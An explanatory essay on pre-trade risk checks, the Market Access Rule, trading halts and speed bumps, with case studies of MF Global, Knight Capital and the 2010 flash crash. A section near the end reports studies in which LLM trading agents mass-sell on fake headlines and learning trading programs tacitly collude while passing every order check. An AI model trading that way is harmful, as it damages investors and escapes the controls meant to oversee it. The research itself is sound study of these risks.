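Every order that reaches an exchange carries the identifier of a member, who is legally responsible for the order. A member broker could lend its identifier to a customer in three ways. With ordinary direct access, the customer's orders passed through the broker's own systems. With filtered sponsored access, they bypassed those systems but still went through pre-trade checks, sometimes on a technology company's equipment. With unfiltered access, they went to the exchange without these checks.

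The Chicago Fed explained in 2010 that customers wanted unfiltered access because pre-trade checks slowed their orders. *Land of Sponsored Access*, an article by Lee, an analyst at the consultancy Aite Group, gives a typical latency of 4 to 8 milliseconds for ordinary direct access. Filtered access with colocation took 550 to 750 microseconds, and unfiltered access took 250 to 350. A typical set of pre-trade checks accounted for only about 125 microseconds, so unfiltered customers probably also saved time by taking a shorter route. Even a single check took five to ten microseconds, the most common winning margin in the London races of 2015.

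Unfiltered access was also cheaper than filtered access, so its popularity doesn't reflect demand for speed alone. Customers had other reasons to borrow a broker's identifier, such as exchanges' high-volume discounts, but they could get those discounts with filtered access too.

Spicer's December 2009 Reuters report, *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading*, names Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial as brokers that sold unfiltered access. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs offered only filtered access, and European markets did not allow unfiltered access.

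Brokers that insisted on checks could lose business. For *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, Clark and Ranjan (2012) interviewed five brokers, one of which had lost customers to rivals offering naked or "light" access. After regulators announced that they would ban naked access, one broker gained customers who had had it elsewhere. An interviewee also complained that exchanges, after becoming profit-making companies, had promoted naked access to attract trading. Even so, some of the largest brokers never sold naked access.

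An unfiltered order might still have been checked. Defenders of the practice argued that customers usually ran sophisticated checks of their own, using limits agreed with the broker, and that the exchange's checks and drop copies would catch any errors those missed. Their objection to duplicate checks was reasonable, but the broker could not be sure that the customer's checks were running. The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, understood that some brokers relied on their customers' assurances alone. It gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

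### Where the 38% estimate comes from

Unfiltered access accounted for 38% of American share trading in 2009, according to the usual estimate. An SEC commissioner cited this figure when the agency proposed its ban in January 2010. The final rule attributes the figure to a *Wall Street Journal* article, which took it from Aite Group. The original source is a 25-page Aite client report, which Lee (2009) also called *Land of Sponsored Access*.

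According to Spicer, Aite based its figures on information from trading venues, brokers, technology suppliers and trading firms, and on its own estimates. The 38% is therefore one consultancy's estimate, not a count from exchange records. Lime Brokerage, which opposed unfiltered access, told the SEC that estimates ranged from 10% to 38%. Aite put all sponsored access, filtered and unfiltered, at half of American trading. But a Nasdaq executive had said in early 2009 that sponsored access might exceed 15% of his exchange's volume.

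The true share is very uncertain, but even 10% of American stock trading is a large amount. According to Aite, unfiltered access rose from 9% of trading in 2005 to 38% in 2009, while filtered access grew only slightly. If customers had mainly wanted volume discounts, filtered access should have grown quickly too. The difference suggests that they wanted the faster and cheaper service, although the data cannot separate the two motives.

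### What trading firms told the Chicago Fed

Chicago Fed researchers conducted more than 30 interviews, mostly with American companies, and published the results in 2011 and 2012. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems said they applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others to reduce latency. This is the most direct evidence linking latency pressure to weaker checks, because the firms themselves gave the reason.

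It is also believable that these firms left out checks to gain speed. A firm that already runs a check on one strategy has paid to develop it, so leaving it out of another saves little money. Speed is worth more in some trades than in others, so a firm under pressure to reduce latency would drop checks selectively, as these firms did.

Brokers were under similar pressure. Some set fewer limits for customers they considered less risky, so those customers' orders could reach the exchange sooner. But some brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order, which suggests that competition led them to improve their checks as well as loosen them. All five brokers that Clark and Ranjan interviewed required a limit on the size of each order. Three required limits on positions during the day, and three required credit limits.

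Some companies relied on others to catch their mistakes. The Chicago Fed found brokers that had no pre-trade checks and depended entirely on the exchange's. Staff at one exchange told Clark and Ranjan that a group of trading firms did the same. Another exchange let market makers choose their own limits, and its staff said that most set them too loose to give any protection. At a third, staff considered credit risk a matter for the clearing house, the organisation that settles trades. Exchanges often set their own limits wide, so an order could pass through several companies without meeting a check that would stop it.

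Runaway algorithms were more common than the researchers had expected. Every exchange had seen at least one, as had two-thirds of the trading firms and two of the four brokers whose customers had direct access. These counts don't measure how often runaway algorithms occurred. One exchange described them as extremely rare, while another saw them or other obvious errors every day in thinly traded options. The exchanges had no common definition of a runaway algorithm, which may explain part of the difference.

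The two brokers described five incidents in all and attributed none of them to a check removed for speed. In 2009, an exchange stopped acknowledging orders for almost two minutes, and a customer's program sent 999,000 orders in that time. Three other incidents resulted from an error in altered code, a message counter that nobody had reset, and a crash that disrupted communication between a trading system and its risk system.

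In the remaining case, people did switch off a check on purpose. In October 2008, a company that was buying a trading firm asked the firm to turn off its risk system near the market close, as part of an inspection before the sale. The risk system had been blocking a fault that nobody knew about. Within 40 seconds, the trading system bought $17 million to $18 million of securities. The firm could not provide collateral for the trades, and its broker had to take them over.

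The study was small. Five exchanges and five brokers took part, along with the four clearing organisations in *How Do Clearing Organizations Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012). That leaves about 16 interviews, or a few more, for trading firms and technology suppliers combined, so "most" of the firms that built their own systems may be only a few firms. The Chicago Fed did not report which checks these firms left out or how much time they saved, and it did not compare accident rates between strategies with more and fewer checks. The interviews are good evidence that some firms weakened checks for speed, but they don't show how much harm this caused.

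### MF Global's wheat loss

On the night of 26 February 2008, Evan Dooley, a broker in the Memphis office of MF Global, began selling wheat futures from his home. Futures are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Dooley was trading for himself, and his account was $3,004 in debt. By morning he had sold more than 16,000 contracts that he did not own, so he would lose money if the price rose. The price then rose by the maximum the exchange allowed in a day. He lost $141 million and could not pay, so MF Global had to cover the loss.

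Within days, chief executive Kevin Davis said the company had deliberately disabled the controls on its internal terminals. According to *MF Global sacrificed risk protection for speed, CEO says*, a Risk.net news report, he said it did so because the controls slowed brokers down when they were entering several telephone orders.

The US futures regulator, the CFTC, reached a different conclusion in December 2009. *In the Matter of MF Global Inc* describes an order-entry system that could reject any order taking a broker over a set position limit. MF Global believed that Dooley had such a limit, but it was configured wrongly and did not restrict his trading. The company had not tested it adequately. The CFTC's order does not mention speed. MF Global settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

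Both explanations could be partly true. Someone may have disabled the limit to speed up order entry without telling the managers who relied on it. But the regulator's findings are also consistent with a simple mistake. Its account probably deserves more weight, because the regulator had almost two years to investigate, while Davis spoke within days of the loss. In March 2010, the Chicago Fed still gave MF Global as an example of a company that had removed limits to trade faster, citing a newspaper article published within a week of the loss.

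Even if Davis was right, MF Global was not competing for microseconds. Its brokers entered orders by hand, and the delay mattered because customers were waiting on the telephone. If the company did turn off the limits to help its busy brokers, it also turned them off for Dooley, who had little use for faster order entry because his only customer had not traded for some time.

Several slower checks also failed, and the desire for speed can't explain those failures. A month earlier, Dooley had completed 1,594 trades in one night with only about $400 in his account, making roughly $37,000. His supervisor told him the volume was "out of line" but did not report it to the compliance department. The supervisor had lent Dooley the money to trade, and commissions from that night's trading repaid part of the loan.

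On the night of the large loss, one employee in New York monitored risk for all of MF Global's American business until 11 p.m. Staff in Singapore and London were responsible for the rest of the night. None of them noticed the trades. The risk department found out at about 10.40 the next morning, more than 16 hours after Dooley started trading.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault caused it to trade 397 million shares in 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

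Knight used a program called a router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

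In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same on–off signal. But a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not have a second person review the work.

When the market opened, the signal activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them in lots of 100, it should have stopped after ten purchases. But the eighth server no longer counted the purchases, so it kept buying. The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. While trying to find the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg began to run on those too.

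Knight could have discovered the problem before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. From about 8.01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not normally read them when they arrived.

No automatic check stopped the trading once it began. Knight tested customers' orders before they reached the router but did not compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block new orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales.

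Senior staff saw large positions building up at the start of trading, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm. It also became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The staff had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

Most of the safeguards missing at Knight would not have slowed any orders. A second technician could have reviewed the servers days before trading began, staff could have received proper alerts instead of emails they ignored, and a program could have compared incoming and outgoing orders in parallel. An automatic block on Knight's total position would have added some delay, because it would have had to run before each order left the router. Latency pressure might explain why Knight had no such block, but the SEC does not give latency as a reason.

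Knight also knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups already had one that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. The firm had received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. This looks more like poor management than a decision to give up safety for speed.

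Knight may also have been in a hurry to release the code. The stock exchange had won approval for its programme only a month before the launch, according to Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012), and had already made 35 changes to its trading rules that year. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) says the exchange hoped to win back business from market makers, so Knight had a commercial reason to take part. This would be pressure to release code quickly, not to trade faster. It also can't explain why Knight left Power Peg on its servers in 2003 or failed to test it in 2005.

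Kitchen Soap (2013), an engineering blog, argues that a list of things Knight failed to do is a product of hindsight and does not explain why people acted as they did. This objection applies to the SEC's order, whose purpose was to establish whether Knight had broken a rule. Investigators could show that a limit was missing without finding out why nobody had built it. The order therefore neither supports nor rules out the speed explanation.

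### Why were the checks missing?

The evidence that pressure to cut latency weakened checks is strongest where fast firms competed for the same trades and could choose how many checks their orders went through. This was true of unfiltered access and of the lighter checks on some strategies. In both cases, firms weakened checks deliberately and routinely, whereas the failures at Knight, and probably at MF Global, were largely failures of testing and supervision.

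This difference may partly reflect which cases become public. A firm that drops a check and has no accident attracts no investigation. Even when there is an accident, outsiders may never hear of it because, as the Chicago Fed pointed out, many high-frequency firms are privately owned and have no customers. The lack of a well-documented disaster caused by latency pressure is therefore only weak evidence that dropping checks for speed was safe.

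Speed also made accidents worse, regardless of why a check was missing. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so the firm acquired billions of dollars of shares before its staff understood the fault. A clerk making the same mistake by hand would have made a few extra trades in that time. An automatic limit on Knight's total position could have stopped the trading much sooner, though ending the competition for speed would not have corrected the firm's faulty installation.

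## What happened when automatic checks and pauses became compulsory?

The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, ended unfiltered access in the United States the following year. Every broker now had to run pre-trade checks, so none could win customers by leaving them out. The fastest traders became slower, trading became slightly cheaper, and technology companies competed to run the checks in less time. The rule did not prevent the accident at Knight Capital, which happened eight months after the rule's last main provision took effect. Checks on single orders can't stop a crash in which many ordinary orders arrive together, so exchanges use automatic pauses for those.

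### What brokers must check

The rule covers brokers' own trading as well as their customers'. Besides the tests of credit, size, price and duplication described earlier, the broker's system must check each order against any legal restriction that it can test before the trade, such as a halt in the share or a ban on a customer trading it. As one example of an error, the SEC describes a person who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000.

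The credit check is hard to do quickly because a customer may be trading on several exchanges at once. The SEC lets brokers divide a customer's credit limit among the exchanges. A customer with a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges can have $200,000 at each, and the broker can then check an order without waiting for data from the other four. Unused credit at one exchange does not allow the broker to raise the limit at another, so the broker might reject an order from a customer who has used only a fifth of the total.

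Some firms wanted the credit check to count only completed trades. The broker would then have blocked further orders only after a customer had gone over the limit, so the check would have run alongside trading instead of holding each order until it passed. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before anyone adds up its trades. But because some strategies cancel most of their orders, the SEC accepted that a broker may count a waiting order at less than its full value if a model shows that the order is unlikely to trade and the broker keeps checking the model's accuracy.

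The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy software from another company, but not from the customer or its affiliates, and only the broker's own staff may change the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of its own checks would be policing itself. The one exception is that another registered broker that knows the final customer better can take over some of the legal checks, though not the credit limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the system complies. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, had compared unfiltered access to lending car keys to a friend without a licence. In remarks quoted in Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013), she said that under the rule the broker has to stay in the car and keep control of it.

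The SEC received 47 letters about its proposal. Several commenters objected that slowing orders would reduce trading and make it more expensive, and one warned that some small firms' algorithms would stop working. The SEC also expected longer latency, less trading and higher costs, but decided that preventing unfiltered access was worth it. Some objected that small brokers would lose a speed advantage, and the SEC replied that the ban applied to all brokers.

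The SEC also argued that competition might eventually force some brokers to sell unfiltered access, which they had refused to do because of the risk. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the example of the two firms, with brokers in place of traders, and a compulsory check resolves it.

However, the same rule does not delay everyone equally. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) reported that, on the day the last main provision took effect, Adam Afshar, the head of an automated trading firm, warned of a two-tier market in which brokers traded fast and their customers traded more slowly. A broker trading for itself checks orders on its own machines, while a customer's orders must pass through the broker's. One letter to the SEC predicted that some trading firms would register as brokers to avoid the extra step.

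### Why trading became cheaper

Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from 14 July 2011, but they had until 30 November to start checking credit and capital limits before each order. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied what happened when this second stage began, using data on 120 American shares divided equally between large, medium and small companies. They compared October and November 2011 with December 2011 and January 2012, adjusting for each share's price, volatility and turnover.

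The fastest reactions became rarer. The researchers measured how long a new best offer stood before someone traded against it. According to the *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*, the proportion of trades in the 200-microsecond group fell by 2.1 percentage points, and the proportion that took longer than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. The groups just above 200 microseconds also shrank slightly, though they should have grown if the checks had only slowed the same traders a little. This fits the researchers' conclusion that some strategies that depended on speed left the market.

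Traders also sent fewer messages. The number of quotes in the medium and small companies' shares fell by about 18,500 a day, where the average over the whole period was about 46,400 a day. The number rose in Canadian shares of similar size, which the rule did not affect.

Market makers benefited. On Nasdaq, they changed or cancelled more of their offers within a few milliseconds of a trade on another exchange, leaving fewer outdated prices for others to take. Adverse selection, measured by how far the price moved against the market maker in the second after a trade, fell by 0.004 percentage points from an average of 0.028% of the share price. The effective spread fell by the same amount, from an average of 0.067%. An investor trading $10,000 of shares therefore saved about 40 cents of the usual $6.70 cost. Market makers' own margins hardly changed, which suggests that competition made them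 pass on the whole saving.

December and January might be unusual months for trading, so the researchers repeated the analysis for the period around 30 November 2012, a year later, and found no significant change. When they subtracted the later winter's pattern from the earlier one, the fall in adverse selection over one second shrank to 0.002%, though over 15 seconds it was still 0.006%. The effect is small and its size is uncertain. Adverse selection did not fall similarly in July 2011, when brokers started to comply with the rest of the rule, which makes the credit check a more likely cause than the publicity around the ban.

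The delay made trading cheaper, though the SEC had expected the reverse, because firms had used much of their speed against market makers. In the earlier example of ten equally fast firms, the market maker withdrew its old offer in time in one case out of ten. If four of its nine rivals give up, it succeeds in one case out of six and can afford a narrower spread. The delay also probably fell more heavily on traders taking old offers than on market makers withdrawing them, because a cancellation reduces what a firm might owe and so needs no credit check. The credit checks thus affected spreads by causing a delay, and exchanges have since designed delays to protect market makers in the same way.

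Chakrabarty and colleagues measured trading costs, so their results provide almost no evidence about safety. They did not count runaway algorithms or blocked errors, and four months would be too short to detect a change in such rare events. Any delay of the same length would have made trading cheaper, even if the check had never caught a mistake. If checks become faster over time, they can still catch just as many errors, but they will do less to protect market makers.

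### Checks built into hardware

Checks soon became faster. A trading firm can no longer ask its broker to skip them, but it can choose the broker that runs them fastest. According to the consultancy estimates cited earlier, a typical set of checks added about 125 microseconds of delay in 2009.

Ordinary software runs checks mostly one after another and shares a processor with other tasks. Engineers can instead build the checks into a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits they configure for one job. The chip can compare an order's price, size and value with their limits all at once, while a separate computer keeps the limits up to date. In 2011 the London company Fixnetix advertised a trading chip with about 20 pre-trade checks and a response time of 740 nanoseconds. This figure came from the seller rather than an independent test, but it was less than a hundredth of the delay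 the consultancy had estimated two years earlier.

The 2025 measurements from Eurex give a better idea of what is possible now. The quickest firms' systems responded in less than 43 nanoseconds. European Union rules require algorithmic trading firms to check orders against limits on price, value and volume before they enter the market. If these firms comply, their checks either fit within the 43 nanoseconds or take place beforehand, on orders prepared in advance.

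A simple compulsory check therefore need not make a competitor lose the race. A chip can quickly compute whether 50,000 is more than 10,000, but it can't receive, within 43 nanoseconds, a count of the shares the firm has just bought in another city, because the message takes milliseconds to arrive. Pressure to reduce latency favours fixed limits on single orders, while checks on a firm's total exposure have to use older information or run in parallel.

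### Do firms set the limits properly?

A broker can run every required check and still set the limits too high to stop anything. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to settle SEC charges that its weak controls had let through orders that disrupted the market at least 15 times. It had set a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. Speed can't explain such a high limit, since a chip compares an order with a low number just as quickly. Convenience is a more likely motive, because a tight limit sometimes blocks a genuine order and someone then has to deal with an angry customer.

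Law360 (2021) reported that fines under the Market Access Rule totalled about $80 million in its first ten years. That ten-year total is only slightly more than the $75 million that Budish and colleagues estimated for a single year of one form of latency arbitrage, though brokers also risk losing their own money in an accident. The article criticised the SEC for regulating by enforcement. The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but does not specify what numbers are reasonable, so brokers had to learn this from other firms' fines.

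FINRA devoted a separate topic to the rule in its annual oversight reports for 2024, 2025 and 2026, which suggests that inspectors still find problems. In these reports, FINRA repeatedly criticizes brokers for setting limits they can't justify, and for raising a customer's limit for a day and forgetting to lower it again.

European rules go further than the American one in some respects. Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once, to have monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and to assess their own controls every year. Britain kept these requirements after it left the EU. In August 2025 its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, published a review of how well firms trading with their own money met the requirements. The regulator found improvements since its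 previous review in 2018, but some firms kept poor records of their tests, and some compliance departments lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who wrote the algorithms.

A check can fail even when the system detects the error, as happened at Citigroup in London. On 2 May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The system also displayed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first few without scrolling and could dismiss them all at once. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm meant to sell the shares over the day. It sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and Swedish share prices briefly fell by about 8%. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

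The trader was a human in the loop who could stop the order, and no rival was racing to place the same one. The weak point was a soft block that one person could override without a second opinion. Having a colleague take a few minutes to review an order that size would have cost the bank almost nothing.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered soon afterwards. Pre-trade checks look for orders that seem wrong, but most of the orders involved that day were intentional and of ordinary size. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

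At 2.32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect the shares it held against a further fall. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon sold them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

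By 2.45 p.m., offers to buy these futures had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all contracts traded in that time, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell 1.7% over about the same period.

At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. A safeguard against chains of stop orders triggered the pause. A stop order becomes an order to sell when the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The exchange's system had calculated that a chain of these orders would move the price too far. During the pause, traders could send new orders but could not trade. More buyers than sellers arrived, and when trading resumed the price steadied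 and then rose.

The five-second pause gave other firms' trading programs time to respond to the low price before the next sale pushed it lower. The original seller, a mutual fund's program, had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 afterwards, while the price was rising. This suggests that the market could absorb the sale once buyers had time to return. However, this is only one event, and nobody can know whether the price would have recovered without the pause.

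The cause of the crash is also disputed. The exchange objected that the fund's sales were a small part of the day's trading. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), summarised in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026), found that the fastest intermediaries did not change their behaviour as prices fell. The intermediaries' programs were working normally, so a test for faulty algorithms would have blocked little.

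Individual shares had no five-second pause, and their problems continued after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved beyond limits the firms had set. Each check protected the firm that used it, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders then met placeholder offers to buy that market makers never expected anyone to accept, and shares in large companies sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those before the crash.

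### Pauses for individual shares

American exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares a month later, and in April 2013 they began to replace them with a system called limit up–limit down. The system calculates a share's average price over the past five minutes and forbids trades more than a set percentage above or below it, usually 5% for large companies' shares. If the average is $100, nobody can buy or sell below $95. If sellers are offering the share at $95 and nobody buys for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes and then restarts with an auction.

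The system combines two protections, a price band and a five-minute pause. The band is a blocking check that applies equally to all traders and takes almost no time. The pause gives people enough time to read the news, call colleagues and decide whether the price makes sense.

On 24 August 2015, trading pauses caused trouble. Chinese shares had fallen sharply overnight, and American prices dropped as soon as the market opened. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day in 471 shares and funds. Most pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share.

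Market makers value such a fund using the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not started trading or were paused. Market makers could not value the funds reliably or protect themselves by trading the shares, so they offered much lower prices or withdrew. A fund's price would then fall to its limit, which paused trading. When trading resumed, there were often still too few buyers, and the fund soon paused again. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by as much as 26%, while SPY, which holds the same shares, fell by about 8%.

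A pause that helps one market can deprive another of the prices it needs. In 2010, the halt covered a single futures contract on a single exchange, so everyone had the same five-second pause. In 2015, trading in hundreds of securities with connected prices stopped and restarted at different times. The exchanges later changed the restart so that other exchanges must wait until the one that lists the share has held its auction, which it can extend when buyers and sellers are far apart.

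Pauses can also create pressure to act quickly, because anyone who tries to sell after a halt begins has to wait. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a model that traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins and so trigger it sooner. This effect is difficult to test because prices near a limit are usually falling fast for other reasons.

### AI trading agents under the same controls

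Supervisors now worry that AI programs will sell at the same time. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that trading firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and make a crash worse. It also warned that a model could learn that crises are profitable. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a further public warning from the Bank in mid-2026. In June 2026, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC 13 questions about AI agents that trade through registered brokers. By that September, Robinhood, a broker used mainly by individuals, had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents.

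Wang and Saxena tested how such agents might behave in a crash. They gave three large language models a shareholding to manage and a fake headline about the company. All three sold everything, and they did the same after reading the false press release that cut the value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the same way. With 400 agents, a single fake headline caused a crash every time, because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

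The agents could also worsen a crash that began without a hoax. In a simulated crash on the scale of the one in 2010, 400 agents that sold when prices dropped increased the loss from 9.2% to 17.3%.

The limit up–limit down pause did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. One likely reason is that it starts only after a 15-second wait, and a crash can do its damage and partly reverse in that time. The broker's pre-trade checks would probably not help much either, because an order to sell the 200 shares in a small investor's account has an ordinary size and a plausible price, and needs no credit. The danger comes from thousands of such orders arriving together, often through different brokers, each of which sees only its own customers' orders.

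Two other controls prevented both kinds of crash in the simulation. One was an automatic halt that froze an agent's orders without waiting for the language model's decision, and the other was a fixed limit on losses that the model could not change. Neither would put an agent at a disadvantage in speed, because a computer can compare a loss with a limit far faster than a language model can decide. Yet none of the 15 published agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed described such a halt. Seven of the designs came with code, and none of those enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the model.

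Pressure to reduce latency is a poor explanation for these gaps. The designs came from academic researchers, and none of the released code could place an order in a real market, so the researchers had less reason to include safeguards. The risk is that companies will copy the designs into products without adding safeguards. The simulation's results also depend on how similar the agents are. Real investors use different models and instructions, which should spread out their sales. However, several other studies that Wang and Saxena cite found that language models tend to make the same errors.

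There is little good evidence on how financial firms govern their use of AI. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals they polled had no working framework for governing AI agents, but this was an informal LinkedIn poll whose respondents chose to take part. In official filings, which are more reliable, 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy on it. A survey cited by Wang and Saxena found that 72% of American banks lacked either a way to shut down an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures.

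Aldridge and Krawciw also point out that pre-trade checks restrict what a program may do, but even with faster hardware they can't detect when a program that keeps learning has stopped following the strategy its owners tested. They cite simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which trading programs learned, without instructions or agreement, to hold back from competing with one another. The programs earned higher profits and the market became less liquid, though every order in such a market could pass its checks on price, size and credit.

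## Did speed bumps slow the race?

The credit checks of 2011 slowed American traders as a side effect of a safety rule, but some exchanges have slowed traders on purpose, with delays called speed bumps. A symmetric speed bump delays every message equally and does not change the race. An asymmetric one lets market makers' cancellations or price changes skip the delay, and spreads have usually narrowed on the exchanges that use one. The only direct test of spending on speed was a laboratory experiment, in which asymmetric delays cut that spending by about a fifth.

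### Who arrives first?

Suppose news makes a market maker's offer out of date. Two rivals send orders to buy at the old price, and the market maker sends a cancellation. The table gives invented arrival times at the matching engine, in microseconds after the news, with no delay and with two kinds of 350-microsecond delay.

| Message | No delay | Delay on every message | Delay only on orders to trade |
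|---|---|---|---|
| First rival's order | 100 | 450 | 450 |
| Market maker's cancellation | 108 | 458 | 108 |
| Second rival's order | 112 | 462 | 462 |
| Winner | First rival | First rival | Market maker |

With an equal delay, the first rival still wins by eight microseconds and has the same reason to avoid slow checks. If it spent ten microseconds testing its order, the order would arrive at 460 microseconds and the market maker would avoid the trade.

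With the asymmetric delay, the cancellation arrives 342 microseconds before the first order. The market maker could take another 300 microseconds to react and still withdraw its offer in time, so it needs neither the fastest connection nor the shortest list of checks. The two rivals still have a reason to race each other, because if the market maker fails to react, the first rival beats the second by 12 microseconds and takes the whole prize.

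Some exchanges delay only orders that would trade at once. Others delay everything except cancellations, so a market maker can withdraw an old offer immediately but has to wait before its new one appears. An exchange can get a similar effect by speeding up cancellations. In *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, a University of Melbourne review of the evidence, Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) give the example of MIAX Pearl, an American options exchange. It offers "purge ports", direct routes to the matching engine that carry only cancellations.

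### Why IEX's delay is not equal for everyone

IEX, an American stock exchange, has the best-known speed bump. Every incoming message passes through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Because cancellations go through the coil too, many people describe the delay as symmetric. Aramian and Comerton-Forde classify it as asymmetric in practice, because IEX can change the price of some waiting orders without sending anything through the coil.

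These are pegged orders, whose owners ask the exchange to keep the price in line with a reference, such as the best price on other exchanges. Suppose the price of a share changes on another exchange, and signals from there take 200 microseconds to reach IEX. A fast trader there immediately sends an order to IEX, which reaches the coil after 200 microseconds and the matching engine after 550. News of the change also takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX, but it bypasses the coil. If IEX's computers need 50 microseconds to calculate the new price, they update the pegged order after 250 microseconds, which is 300 microseconds before the fast trader's order reaches the matching engine.

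The calculation time is invented, but the travel time is realistic. In *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeals court's opinion on IEX, Rosenbaum (2026) gives the travel time between exchanges' data centres in New Jersey as 185 to 341 microseconds.

A market maker that sent its own cancellation would get no such protection, because its message would have to go through the coil like everyone else's. IEX protects only the orders that the exchange itself reprices. The owners of those orders do not need to react quickly, so they have no reason to cut their response times on that exchange.

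### What happened to trading costs?

According to Aramian and Comerton-Forde, Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain (2020) found that IEX's speed bump narrowed spreads across the American market. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, cite Hu (2019), who found that spreads narrowed and market makers lost less to adverse selection after the SEC approved IEX as a national exchange in 2016.

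An effect on the whole market is surprising, because IEX handled only about 2% of trading. Hu's result also concerns IEX's approval as an exchange, but IEX had already been delaying orders since October 2013. Approval gave the prices displayed on IEX a protected status, which generally stops other exchanges from trading at worse prices. That change might have affected spreads even without a speed bump.

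Canada's speed bump has a clearer starting date, but there is less agreement about its effects. In September 2015 the Toronto exchange TSX Alpha began delaying incoming orders by a random one to three milliseconds. Offers that would wait in the order book could skip the delay if they were large enough. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017) found that liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price, worsened across the Canadian market.

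Their explanation is that market makers could avoid ordinary customers as well as fast traders. Suppose an investor wants 3,000 shares and sends an order for 1,000 to each of three exchanges. The orders trade immediately on the two exchanges without a delay. Market makers on Alpha see those trades and cancel their offers while the third order is still waiting. The investor gets 2,000 shares and has to pay more for the rest, even though it was not racing anyone.

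Anderson, Andrews and colleagues studied the same event and did not find this harm. In a 2018 version of their paper, they found that Alpha's change had no effect on liquidity across the market. In the version published in 2022, they found a neutral to slightly positive effect, as the effective spread fell slightly and more shares were on offer. Frequent users of Alpha completed more of their orders and traded in larger amounts. Anderson and colleagues conclude that investors who cared less about speed moved to Alpha and those who cared more traded elsewhere. Both papers could be partly right if Alpha served its regular users well while investors who spread large orders over several exchanges did worse.

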